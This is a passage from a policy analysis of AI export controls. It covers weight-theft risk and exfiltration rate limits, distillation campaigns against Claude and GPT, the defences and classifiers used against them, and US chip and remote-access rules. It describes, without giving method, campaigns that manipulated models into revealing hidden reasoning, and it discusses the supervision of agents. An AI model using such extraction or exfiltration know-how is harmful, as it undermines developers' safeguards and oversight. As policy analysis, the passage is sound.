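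The June export order took Mythos 5 away from the American organisations that defend critical infrastructure for two weeks, when the best open model was still a few months behind. A control meant to give defenders time can waste some of it if it also locks them out of the model.

The British agency's findings suggest that many organisations had not used the time. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new techniques, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Companies could have installed updates and required a second login step without Mythos, and those that had put this off since April would probably have kept putting it off if the delay had been longer.

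## Guarding unreleased weights and screening users

A developer that hosts its model has to protect the weights from theft and keep rivals from training on the model's answers. In principle, it can keep all of the weights from outsiders, since they never need to leave its servers. But the company sells the answers, so it can only choose who gets them and how much of the model's reasoning they reveal.

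### Why one theft is enough

A developer cannot recall stolen weights any more than published ones, so a single theft is enough to permanently lose control of them. The stolen model would fall behind its developer's newer ones, but given the lags measured in 2026, it could stay ahead of any downloadable model for months.

The developer has to protect every copy, and a popular model runs in many data centres. Anthropic, for example, also sells Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a model ran at 20 sites and each had a 1 percent chance a year of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 18 percent. Some copies have been kept in riskier places. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though they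 were likely to stop.

RAND's 2024 study of weight security is still the usual reference on how a theft might happen. It describes 38 attack routes, which Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* explains fall into nine categories. Attackers might exploit a software flaw, use an employee's stolen password, bribe an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery or walk into the building. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, from a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, adds that the researchers estimated how feasible each route would be for different kinds of attacker. They then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a company could probably stop:

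| Security level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states when the theft is a top priority |

Export controls are mainly meant to keep weights from rival states, so levels 4 and 5 matter most. A company at level 3 could protect its model from most criminals but still lose it to the intelligence service of a country BIS would never license exports to. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to get there.

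It is hard to tell how far developers have come since, because, as the FAR.AI speaker pointed out, companies do not publicly state their level. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stronger security against criminals, corporate spies and most insiders, but not against states that specifically targeted the company. That is roughly level 3. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) suggested only that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures needed at the lower levels. A determined state could therefore probably still steal a frontier model.

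### Leaks and thefts since 2024

In the clearest public leak, someone posted an unreleased Mistral model on Hugging Face in January 2024 under the name Miqu. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had watermarked the customer's copy, which can help trace a leak but cannot undo it. The model was old, so the leak did little harm. As with Meta's LLaMA, the file got out through someone who had permission to hold it.

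In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Over about a year, Ding copied thousands of pages to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres, not model weights, but an insider with access to weights might have taken those in much the same way.

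Undisclosed thefts may be more serious. In July 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff at the time but not the public. A state that stole weights would have even less reason to disclose it, and the developer might never notice.

### Slowing the file down

Weights are much larger than most secrets, which helps defenders. An engineer can memorise a training trick, but a copy of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. If the servers that hold the weights can send out only a little data each second, a thief who controls them needs a long time to send the file over the network, which gives the company time to notice.

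The table shows how long it would take to transfer Kimi K3's weights out at different speeds, both at full size and compressed to half that size. The compressed version would work slightly less well.

| Permitted rate | Full file (2.8 terabytes) | Half-size copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 gigabytes a second (a fast data-centre link) | 37 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 100 megabytes a second | 8 hours | 4 hours |
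| 1 megabyte a second | 32 days | 16 days |
| 200 kilobytes a second | 162 days | 81 days |

A host can't set the limit at zero, because customers need their answers, but text takes up little data. At four bytes a token, a rack of chips that writes 50,000 tokens a second sends out only about 200 kilobytes a second. The host could cap the rack at that rate without slowing anybody's answers, and a thief using the rack's whole allowance would need more than five months to get the full file out.

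The limit is much weaker if the thief controls many racks. A hundred racks, each sending a different piece, could get the file out in 1.6 days. A cap on the company's total traffic would not help, because a service that writes a trillion tokens a day sends out about 4 terabytes of text, which is more than the whole of Kimi K3. So the company also has to check what is leaving, for example by rerunning a sample of requests to see whether the model would have written the text that went out.

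Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing data and hoped to lower the limits until a thief could hardly copy the weights before someone noticed. These limits don't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, so RAND's other advice matters as much. SecurityWeek summarises that advice as giving few people access to the weights and hardening every system through which someone might extract them.

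### What a licence adds against a thief

Someone who steals model weights will not apply for a licence to export them. Sending them abroad without one would be an additional crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, but the Economic Espionage Act already allows up to 15 years for stealing trade secrets for a foreign government. The extra five years will hardly deter a hacker working for an intelligence service in Beijing or Moscow, whom American police cannot arrest.

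A licensing rule can still make theft harder by changing what law-abiding companies do. If a developer needs permission for each foreign site, it will probably keep copies at fewer sites. In the example above, going from 20 sites to five lowers the chance of losing a copy from 18 percent to 5 percent. BIS could also make secure storage a condition of the licence, as it did for copies abroad in the 2025 rule. And it could punish a cloud company in a third country that knowingly ran a stolen model, at least if the company did business in the United States.

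But a foreign spy would probably try the developer's own data centres and staff as well. The 2025 rule set no security standard for a company that kept its weights in the United States, because storing a file domestically is not an export. Congress could set such a standard directly, which would protect the weights whether or not anyone applied to export them.

### Knowing who the customer is

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) lists espionage and distillation separately among the ways Chinese developers can close the gap. Even perfect security for the weights would not prevent distillation, which relies on answers that customers obtain legitimately, or appear to.

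The simplest defence is to refuse some customers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*, Anthropic's ban on sales in China also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. The resellers behind the distillation campaigns got around the ban, so a regional ban works only as well as the company's checks on who is buying.

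Some developers collected Claude's answers without using fake accounts of their own. In its September report, Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from applications and routing services that logged users' conversations. It also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect customers' conversations. An identity check on those customers might find nothing wrong, because many were presumably ordinary programmers who didn't know where their conversations were going.

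Anthropic asks for proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans the account if the user does not provide it. This is far less intrusive than checking every user's status, as the June export order would have required, but it depends on Anthropic noticing the suspicious account.

Trade-secret law may not help developers much, since a company can hardly call an answer secret after selling it to a customer. Distillers also don't need to break into anything. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that began in July 2026, in which the operators manipulated the models into revealing reasoning that OpenAI meant to hide, without breaking encryption or entering a database. Congress could pass new restrictions, but Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that policymakers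 should first ask how much distillation contributes to the threat.

### Finding a campaign in ordinary traffic

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 a day per account, about as many as a programmer running several AI agents might send. A single account may therefore not look unusual, so the evidence is mostly in what many accounts have in common.

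Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time. Bans alone did not stop Alibaba, which quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so finding one network can disrupt several companies.

Developers also use classifiers, smaller models that scan requests and answers and flag attempts to extract reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic's classifier has a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, close to that of its safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

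Even a rate that low can produce many mistakes. Suppose a service gets a billion requests a day and 100,000 of them come from distillers. A classifier that caught 95 percent of those and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the rest would flag 95,000 requests correctly and about a million by mistake. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01 percent, about half the flagged requests would still be legitimate. Blocking one request by mistake is a nuisance, but banning a customer because of a flag alone would be unfair, so companies need other evidence before they close accounts.

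### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI have concentrated on protecting the step-by-step reasoning their reasoning models produce, because it is so useful for training a student model. They show users only a summary of it.

Wallstreetcn reports an Anthropic experiment on how much this helps. Student models trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while student models trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent. Those trained on summaries failed about 44 percent more often, but their score is still good.

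The amount of protection depends on how good the student was before training. A student that started at 70 percent learned almost nothing from the summaries, and hiding the reasoning removed more than 80 percent of the benefit. When the student started at 50 percent, the summaries still gave it about 70 percent of the benefit of the full reasoning.

OpenAI got a similar result, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). It trained student models on coding and defensive security work, and those given the exact reasoning did better than those given summaries, even after a light round of reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that look effective straight after distillation fail once the student is trained further with reinforcement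 learning. A Chinese developer would certainly do more than a light round, so the advantage of full reasoning may be smaller in practice than in either company's experiment.

Researchers have also tried changing the teacher's text to make it less useful for training. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) notes that the best earlier methods also made the teacher noticeably worse, which no company would accept in a product. Other researchers put statistical watermarks in the text, hoping to recognise them later in a student's output, but these produce enough false alarms that an accused company could plausibly deny copying. The paper proposes having another model rewrite the teacher's reasoning instead.

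### What the new defences achieved

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reports early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying, more specifically, that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

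According to Wallstreetcn, Anthropic restricts what users can do with the encrypted record of Claude's reasoning, blocks attempts to extract it, and makes repeated attempts harder and more expensive by tightening usage limits and charging for blocked requests. The company has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack.

The newest restrictions apply to the encrypted record. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company's software now checks that each record comes back with the conversation that produced it. On several recent models, only the account that created a record, or one linked to it, can use it, so a transcript becomes less useful when Anthropic bans the account it came from. The conversation check covers all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on most models it covers only accounts created since August 31, 2026, because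 Anthropic found the most abuse among new accounts.

OpenAI measured its defences with simulated attacks. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) reports that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0 percent of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026) reports that the success rate for extracting reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent.

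These are large improvements, but both companies were measuring attacks they knew about. Anthropic's total leaves out any campaign it hasn't detected, and OpenAI's testers may not have thought of what a rival will try next. Even a low success rate won't protect a model if the host lets people keep trying. According to Anthropic's September report, one developer sent more than 12,000 test requests, found the few approaches that worked and used those in a larger campaign. Limits on repeated attempts may matter as much as the classifier's accuracy.

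Cutting the data by 90 percent probably cuts the benefit by less. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by an industry body of leading AI developers, explains that a student's abilities depend partly on how many answers its developer can get. But the first million good answers are likely to teach it more than the tenth million. Anthropic found large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. A 90 percent cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have left 15 million, nearly as many as the total for three companies that alarmed Anthropic in February. A 99 percent cut would have left only 1.5 million, so which end of the range is right matters a great deal.

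### What honest customers and the company lose

Wallstreetcn reports that Anthropic gave up "meaningful" revenue by turning away distillers who would have paid for trillions of tokens. At the average Opus price assumed earlier, $9 per million tokens, each trillion tokens would have earned $9 million. Competitors with weaker defences can take that money, and Anthropic admits that doing nothing would be easier.

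Some legitimate developers have to change their software, because programs often shorten a long conversation or change the model's tools partway through, and Anthropic's check now treats that as tampering. Developers can switch to the methods Anthropic supports or let Anthropic discard the affected reasoning. If the reasoning is discarded, Claude may write many more tokens to finish the task, and the customer pays for them. Since September 24, customers have also had to pay for requests that the classifier blocks by mistake.

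Hiding the reasoning also makes AI agents harder to supervise. O'Shei objects that users pay for these tokens and need them, since an agent's reasoning is often the first sign that it has stopped following instructions. A summary may leave out the sentence that would have warned them. This reduces safety, though a developer could limit the harm by monitoring the full reasoning itself and alerting the customer.

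Companies may want to keep their defences secret, because attackers can probe the ones they can see. Anthropic tried invisible safeguards of some kind when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it apologised and called this "the wrong tradeoff", because users should know which safeguards apply to them and why.

### Where distillers can go instead

Anthropic's September report contains a good test of whether strong defences at one company are enough. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity, but Fable's safeguards made the data so poor that Z.ai gave up on Fable. Its employees then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, expressly because they thought these models' safeguards were weaker. The other company's model solved the hacking problems, and Opus mostly graded the solutions.

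The defence worked for Fable but achieved little overall, because GLM-5.3 could still write complete exploits by itself. Anthropic's own older model was one of the weak points, so a developer has to protect or retire its old models as well as guard its newest. Access controls are a chokepoint only if every provider of a good enough teacher model has them.

Sharing information between developers would help with this. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they pass on signs of attack to other companies. If a network of fake accounts loses access to Claude, GPT and Gemini on the same day, it has to start again. But sharing cannot make a company act on what it learns, and distillers will choose the company least interested in screening.

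Open-weight teachers are harder to control. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, generate as much of its reasoning as their compute allows, and train a student on it without opening an account. Guarding Claude will hardly slow a developer whose own model is well behind Kimi. It affects Moonshot much more, because Moonshot already has Kimi and needs either a stronger teacher or its own research to improve on it. Access controls can therefore slow the best open developers, and through them everyone who learns from their models, but they cannot stop anyone from reaching the level of the best open model.

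American companies also cannot recall the answers that distillers already have. Those answers will become less useful as models improve, because training on Opus 4.7's answers does little to reproduce what a later model does better. MiniMax's rapid switch to a new Claude model in February suggests that distillers care a good deal about training on the newest model.

### Holding back the strongest models

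A developer can avoid the screening problem for its best model by selling it to very few customers, since it is much easier to know a few hundred vetted organisations than a billion users. Anthropic reported no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it had not opened to the public.

Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro reached about the level of Mythos 5 on the British government's hacking tests within five months. Moonshot may have got there partly by training on the outputs of weaker Claude models that were on sale. Anthropic found that a model distilled this way can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges it learns from contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Withholding a model therefore does less good if a slightly weaker one from the same family is available to everyone.

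Independent work probably contributed too. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that distillation is far from the only factor in Chinese companies' progress, and even perfect screening would leave the other factors in place.

The defences of autumn 2026 are too new to have affected the measured lags. Moonshot was already offering Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model in October, so it must have collected most of the training data before then. If the defences work, the lag should grow for models trained in 2027, towards the 11 to 15 months estimated earlier for a follower that can't distil at all. A chip shortage or a decision in Beijing to withhold weights could also lengthen the lag, so a longer lag would not prove that screening was the cause.

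## Restricting chips and rented computing power

Restricting chips is less futile than restricting published weights, because chips cannot be downloaded. Fine-tuning a strong open model can cost less than a phone, but it is by far the smallest job that developers do with AI chips. Training a frontier base model, running large-scale reinforcement learning or serving many agents takes at least a thousand times more computing.

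### How much computing each job takes

The table gives rough needs in H100-hours, where one H100-hour is an hour's work by one Nvidia H100 chip. Like the earlier cost estimates, it assumes that an H100 trains models at 34 percent of its theoretical speed. It assumes 5 percent for generating text, which uses chips less efficiently. The reinforcement learning and distillation examples assume a model that uses 32 billion parameters for each token.

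| Job | Example | H100-hours | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier base model | 10^25 to 10^26 operations | 8 million to 83 million | 3,800 to 38,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 100 million attempts of 30,000 tokens each | 1.55 million | 720 |
| Distillation from a downloaded teacher | Generating 1 trillion tokens and training on them | 520,000 | 240 |
| Fine-tuning | Kimi K3 on 100 million tokens | at most 1,400 | less than one |
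| Running agents | 100,000 agents for 90 days | 35 million | 16,000 |

Chips are a chokepoint for frontier base models. At around $30,000 each, 38,000 H100s would cost more than $1 billion, and they would have to be in one place or in closely connected sites. The developer also needs chips for experiments before the final run.

Reinforcement learning can be much cheaper than in the table. DeepSeek's $294,000 for the additional training behind R1 equals about 147,000 chip-hours, if it paid the same $2 an hour as for V3. But the table's example has only about 20 times as many attempts as R1-Zero, and a model that practises long tasks with software tools may write far more than 30,000 tokens per attempt.

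When a Chinese company distills Claude by training a model on its answers, the chips that run Claude do most of the computing. The company needs only about 160,000 chip-hours to train on a trillion tokens. If Anthropic stops it from collecting answers, the company has to generate them with an open model on its own chips, which more than triples the computing it needs. Chip controls and defences against distillation therefore reinforce each other.

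Chip controls hardly affect fine-tuning. Kimi K3 is too big for one chip, but 64 H100s could finish the fine-tuning job in the table within a day. A government would have to block nearly all ordinary server rentals to stop someone from getting 64 chips for a day.

The estimate for agents starts from a rack of 72 newer chips that generates 50,000 tokens a second. If each agent generates 50 tokens a second, the rack can run 1,000 agents, and 100,000 agents need 100 racks, or 7,200 chips, each about as fast as 2.3 H100s. A state attacking thousands of networks at once needs computing on this scale for as long as the attack lasts. But a criminal group can run ten agents on a server or two, so chip controls offer little protection against small attackers with a good open model.

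### Chip controls up to 2026

BIS first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on October 7, 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, which stayed within the limits because it exchanged data with other chips more slowly than an H100, though it computed about as fast. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the restrictions to such chips by covering fast chips even if their links to other chips were slow.

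Since November 17, 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send these chips to a Chinese company's offices and subsidiaries anywhere in the world. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement in May 2026, which suggests that some exporters had been ignoring it.

Washington has also loosened the controls. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to sell certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. Its conditions limit total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen remote users.

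Allowing China half as many chips as American customers buy is a generous limit. If American customers bought 100,000 of a chip as fast as the H100, BIS could approve 50,000 for China. A company with all 50,000 could perform 10^26 operations in about ten weeks.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore could not legally buy advanced chips without a licence, but it could rent time on them from a Malaysian company. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the American law firm Wiley, traces this to the US Bureau of Industry and Security's old advisory opinions on remote access, which left rented computing capacity outside the export regulations.

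The November 2026 rule narrows this loophole. BIS (2026) announced that it had issued the rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip controls, and that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it.

Some summaries describe the rule as treating remote access as an export, but it works less directly. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it regulates the chips a data centre uses. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips within a foreign country needs a licence if they know two things about the data centre that will use them:

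- It provides "significant" computing power to certain customers.
- Those customers, or their ultimate parent companies, have their headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

The rule can apply to a data centre in any foreign country. It also covers later changes in how the chips are used. If a Malaysian company buys chips for local customers and then rents them to Moonshot, it may need a licence even though the chips never leave the building. The rule also applies to American chips in foreign-made servers.

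The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media company's users. The exemption spares ordinary businesses, but the same chips can also train a language model, so the data centre would have to know both who its customer is and what that customer is running.

### What counts as significant

BIS set the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit equals about 760 H100s, or about 200 of Nvidia's newer B300s.

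A customer just below the limit, with 758 H100s, could perform about 8 × 10^24 operations in a year, more than Epoch AI estimates for all of Kimi K2.5's training. Reaching 10^26 operations would take more than 12 years. The rule would therefore still allow fine-tuning, but it would stop a Chinese company from training a frontier base model on a legally rented cluster abroad unless BIS gave the data centre's suppliers a licence.

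A company might try to rent 700 H100s from each of ten data centres. BIS anticipated this by adding up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Pre-training a model across ten sites would require such close links. But a company could probably still serve many foreign customers by running a separate copy of a finished model at each site, without linking the sites closely. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's analysis, Chinese developers may move training to China and run their finished models overseas.

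It is less clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. Wiley writes of computing power provided to "an entity", but Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". If BIS counts customers together, eight Chinese start-ups renting 100 H100s each would put a data centre at the limit. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest, and that they tell BIS about problems with the threshold during the comment period.

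### Five more countries, and when the rule applies

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal there, and the commerce secretary can add other countries. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says these reports must be monthly. An American cloud company can therefore still fill a data centre in Malaysia with advanced chips, but the restriction on remote access applies if it rents more than the permitted amount to Chinese customers.

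Reports differ on the dates. The Associated Press wrote in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) that the rule took effect immediately on November 16. That was the day BIS filed it for public inspection, and by its own terms it took effect on publication three days later. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, applies a 90-day grace period to companies with pending chip sales. Morrison Foerster, citing the section of the regulations, applies it to data centres that were already serving Chinese customers, and gives shipments already on their way only 30 days. The lawyers' account is probably right:

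| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Licences for chips used to give Chinese companies significant remote access | November 19, 2026 |
| Licences for shipments to the five added countries | November 19, 2026 |
| Last day for qualifying shipments already on their way | December 21, 2026 |
| Last day for public comments | January 19, 2027 |
| Deadline for data centres already serving such customers to get a licence | February 17, 2027 |

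(Thirty days from November 19 is a Saturday, which presumably explains why AIAIAI.FYI gives Monday, December 21.)

Data centres that miss the February deadline may "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a company that wants to buy Nvidia's next chips. In the rule, BIS also makes claims about the legality of earlier rentals. Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable because data centres had BIS's own opinions to rely on.

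A large gap remains inside the United States. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), points out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act has passed the House but is not yet law. For now, a Chinese developer that BIS has shut out of data centres in Malaysia could in principle train its model in the United States.

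### Z.ai and Moonshot

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, offers the best early evidence that American restrictions are slowing Chinese developers. It appeared on November 26, a week after the rule took effect, and relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies. Two said Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so.

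The sources attribute different parts of the delay to different causes:

| Company | Reported effect | Cause given | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 missed its planned release in November | Partly better safeguards against distillation | Yes |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 could slip from the end of 2026 to early 2027 or later | The new limits on computing | Not yet |
| Moonshot | The time between major releases could double from six months to a year or more | Complete loss of overseas computing | Not yet |

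The only delay that had already happened was therefore due partly to the defences against distillation. The chip rule's effects were still forecasts, which makes sense because existing rentals can continue until February. Moonshot's forecast also assumes that it loses all its overseas computing, but the rule lets it keep renting small amounts, and BIS could grant some licences. People close to these companies may have reasons to exaggerate the problem while BIS is still taking comments, but they may also have reasons to play it down if the companies want to reassure investors and customers.

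If Moonshot's forecast is right, the consequences are larger than a six-month delay to one model would suggest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was already about two months behind the best closed models when its weights came out. If its successor takes six months to arrive, K3.1 Pro will be about eight months behind by then, or about 14 months behind if the successor takes a year. Another Chinese developer could release a better open model in the meantime, but that developer would probably face the same shortage.

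The earlier formula for lag gives a second estimate. If a follower loses half its computing power, its lag grows by ln 2 / ln G years, where G is the yearly growth in effective compute. Even a control that halved Chinese computing power would therefore add only about five months to China's lag if effective compute grows sixfold a year, and just over three months if it grows twelvefold.

Suppliers have already reacted. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Data centres with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused related loans. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

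Rental prices also fell slightly, with an hour on a B300 going from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24, according to The Business Times. The drop is consistent with Chinese customers leaving the market, but shares in AI companies were falling at the same time, so demand may have weakened for other reasons.

### Smuggled chips

A rule on renting does not affect chips that have already reached China illegally. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power are now there. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million of them. If one developer could use them all together, it could perform 10^26 operations in less than four days. But the chips are spread across many owners and sites, and some are presumably in clusters too small for pre-training.

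Part of the evidence is in public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where it was made, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures.

The same category includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. But Nanos and colleagues calculate that the servers coming through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server and about as much as one with eight advanced AI chips. They find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026, which at $400,000 a server would be about 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips.

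This is good evidence that many AI servers reached China indirectly, but not that all of them arrived illegally. Prices jumped in 2026, the year BIS began considering licences for some advanced chips, so a few of these servers may have been legal. SemiAnalysis's total of 1.5 gigawatts is also hard for outsiders to check, because it rests on private data that the firm sells.

Enforcement has been slow. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, is under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's sites with the Singapore police in June, the month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. In November 2026, the treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been late to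 restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Chips remain useful for several years, so by the end of a two-year investigation, a buyer may already have had much of their use.

Even so, smuggling chips is far harder than copying weights. A smuggler has to buy each server, find someone to pose as the customer, move more than a hundred kilograms of equipment and get it repaired without Nvidia's help. The police can seize the equipment, and the smuggler can't make more chips by copying the ones that get through.

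### Chinese chips and better methods

Chinese companies can also buy from Huawei, whose Ascend 910C is about four fifths as fast as an H100 on paper. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That equals about 160,000 H100s, which is enough for a frontier training run. But those chips have to supply every company in China that can't get Nvidia chips. Production has probably grown since. If SemiAnalysis is roughly right about smuggling, though, American chips still gave China more computing power than a year of Huawei's production at the 2025 rate.

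Huawei has depended on foreign suppliers too. In 2024, analysts took apart one of its AI chips and found a part made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, although TSMC was not supposed to supply Huawei. The November rule gives chip factories and packagers fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they are making for a Chinese designer needs no licence. Like the limits on chipmaking equipment, the rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from replacing the chips they can no longer buy.

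Better methods reduce the need for chips of any kind. On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. If so, Z.ai can serve a model of that quality with about a third of the memory. The saving in computation could differ, because it depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token.

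GLM-5.4 suggests that a chip shortage won't stop Chinese developers from releasing better models. It is weaker evidence that they can do without large training runs, because Z.ai reused a base model it already had and is still training a model with 3 trillion parameters. Training a model that large would make little sense if the new design had made size unimportant. American developers can also adopt the design once they understand it, and they have more chips to use with it.

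### Whether chip controls have failed

Critics of the controls, such as Chatham House and some of Just Security's contributors, judge them by their results and have a good case. The controls began before GPT-4 was released, yet the best open models, most of them now Chinese, have since gone from more than a year behind the best closed models to a few months behind. The controls have also sent customers who would have preferred Nvidia to Huawei, and those customers help pay for Huawei's next chips.

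Supporters reply that Chinese companies have caught up by using American chips and the answers of American models. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argued this in 2025, and Anthropic argued in February 2026 that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. On this view, the controls have never been properly tested. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule, companies could legally rent better ones abroad until November 2026, and smugglers brought in many more. A government that closed these routes and stopped distillation at the same time could expect a much longer lag.

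Supporters of the controls explain the past better. Nobody knows how short the lag would have been without the controls, so a short lag doesn't show that they had no effect. Moonshot's staff apparently expect to slow down a lot if they lose their rented computing power. But the controls don't fully explain the leaders' tenfold advantage in computing power, since American companies also spend far more on data centres.

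Supporters have a weaker case that the controls will work in the future. Each time BIS has tightened the rules, companies have found another way to get computing power, and supporters can blame the next failure on a loophole that officials haven't closed yet. If smugglers brought in chips equivalent to a million H100s when doing so was already illegal, a stricter rule won't achieve much without many more inspectors. The US government also weakens its argument when it considers selling China chips as fast as the H100 while forbidding Malaysian companies to rent out 800 of them.

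The next two years should provide better evidence, although the chip rule came only weeks after Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences against distillation, and either could cause a slowdown. The two should affect different stages of development. Losing chips mainly makes it harder to pre-train large base models, while losing Claude's answers mainly makes it harder to teach a base model to reason and use tools. If Chinese developers keep improving their existing base models but new ones arrive late or smaller than planned, chips are the more likely cause. If large new base models arrive on time but reason less well than expected, the cause is probably the defences against distillation.

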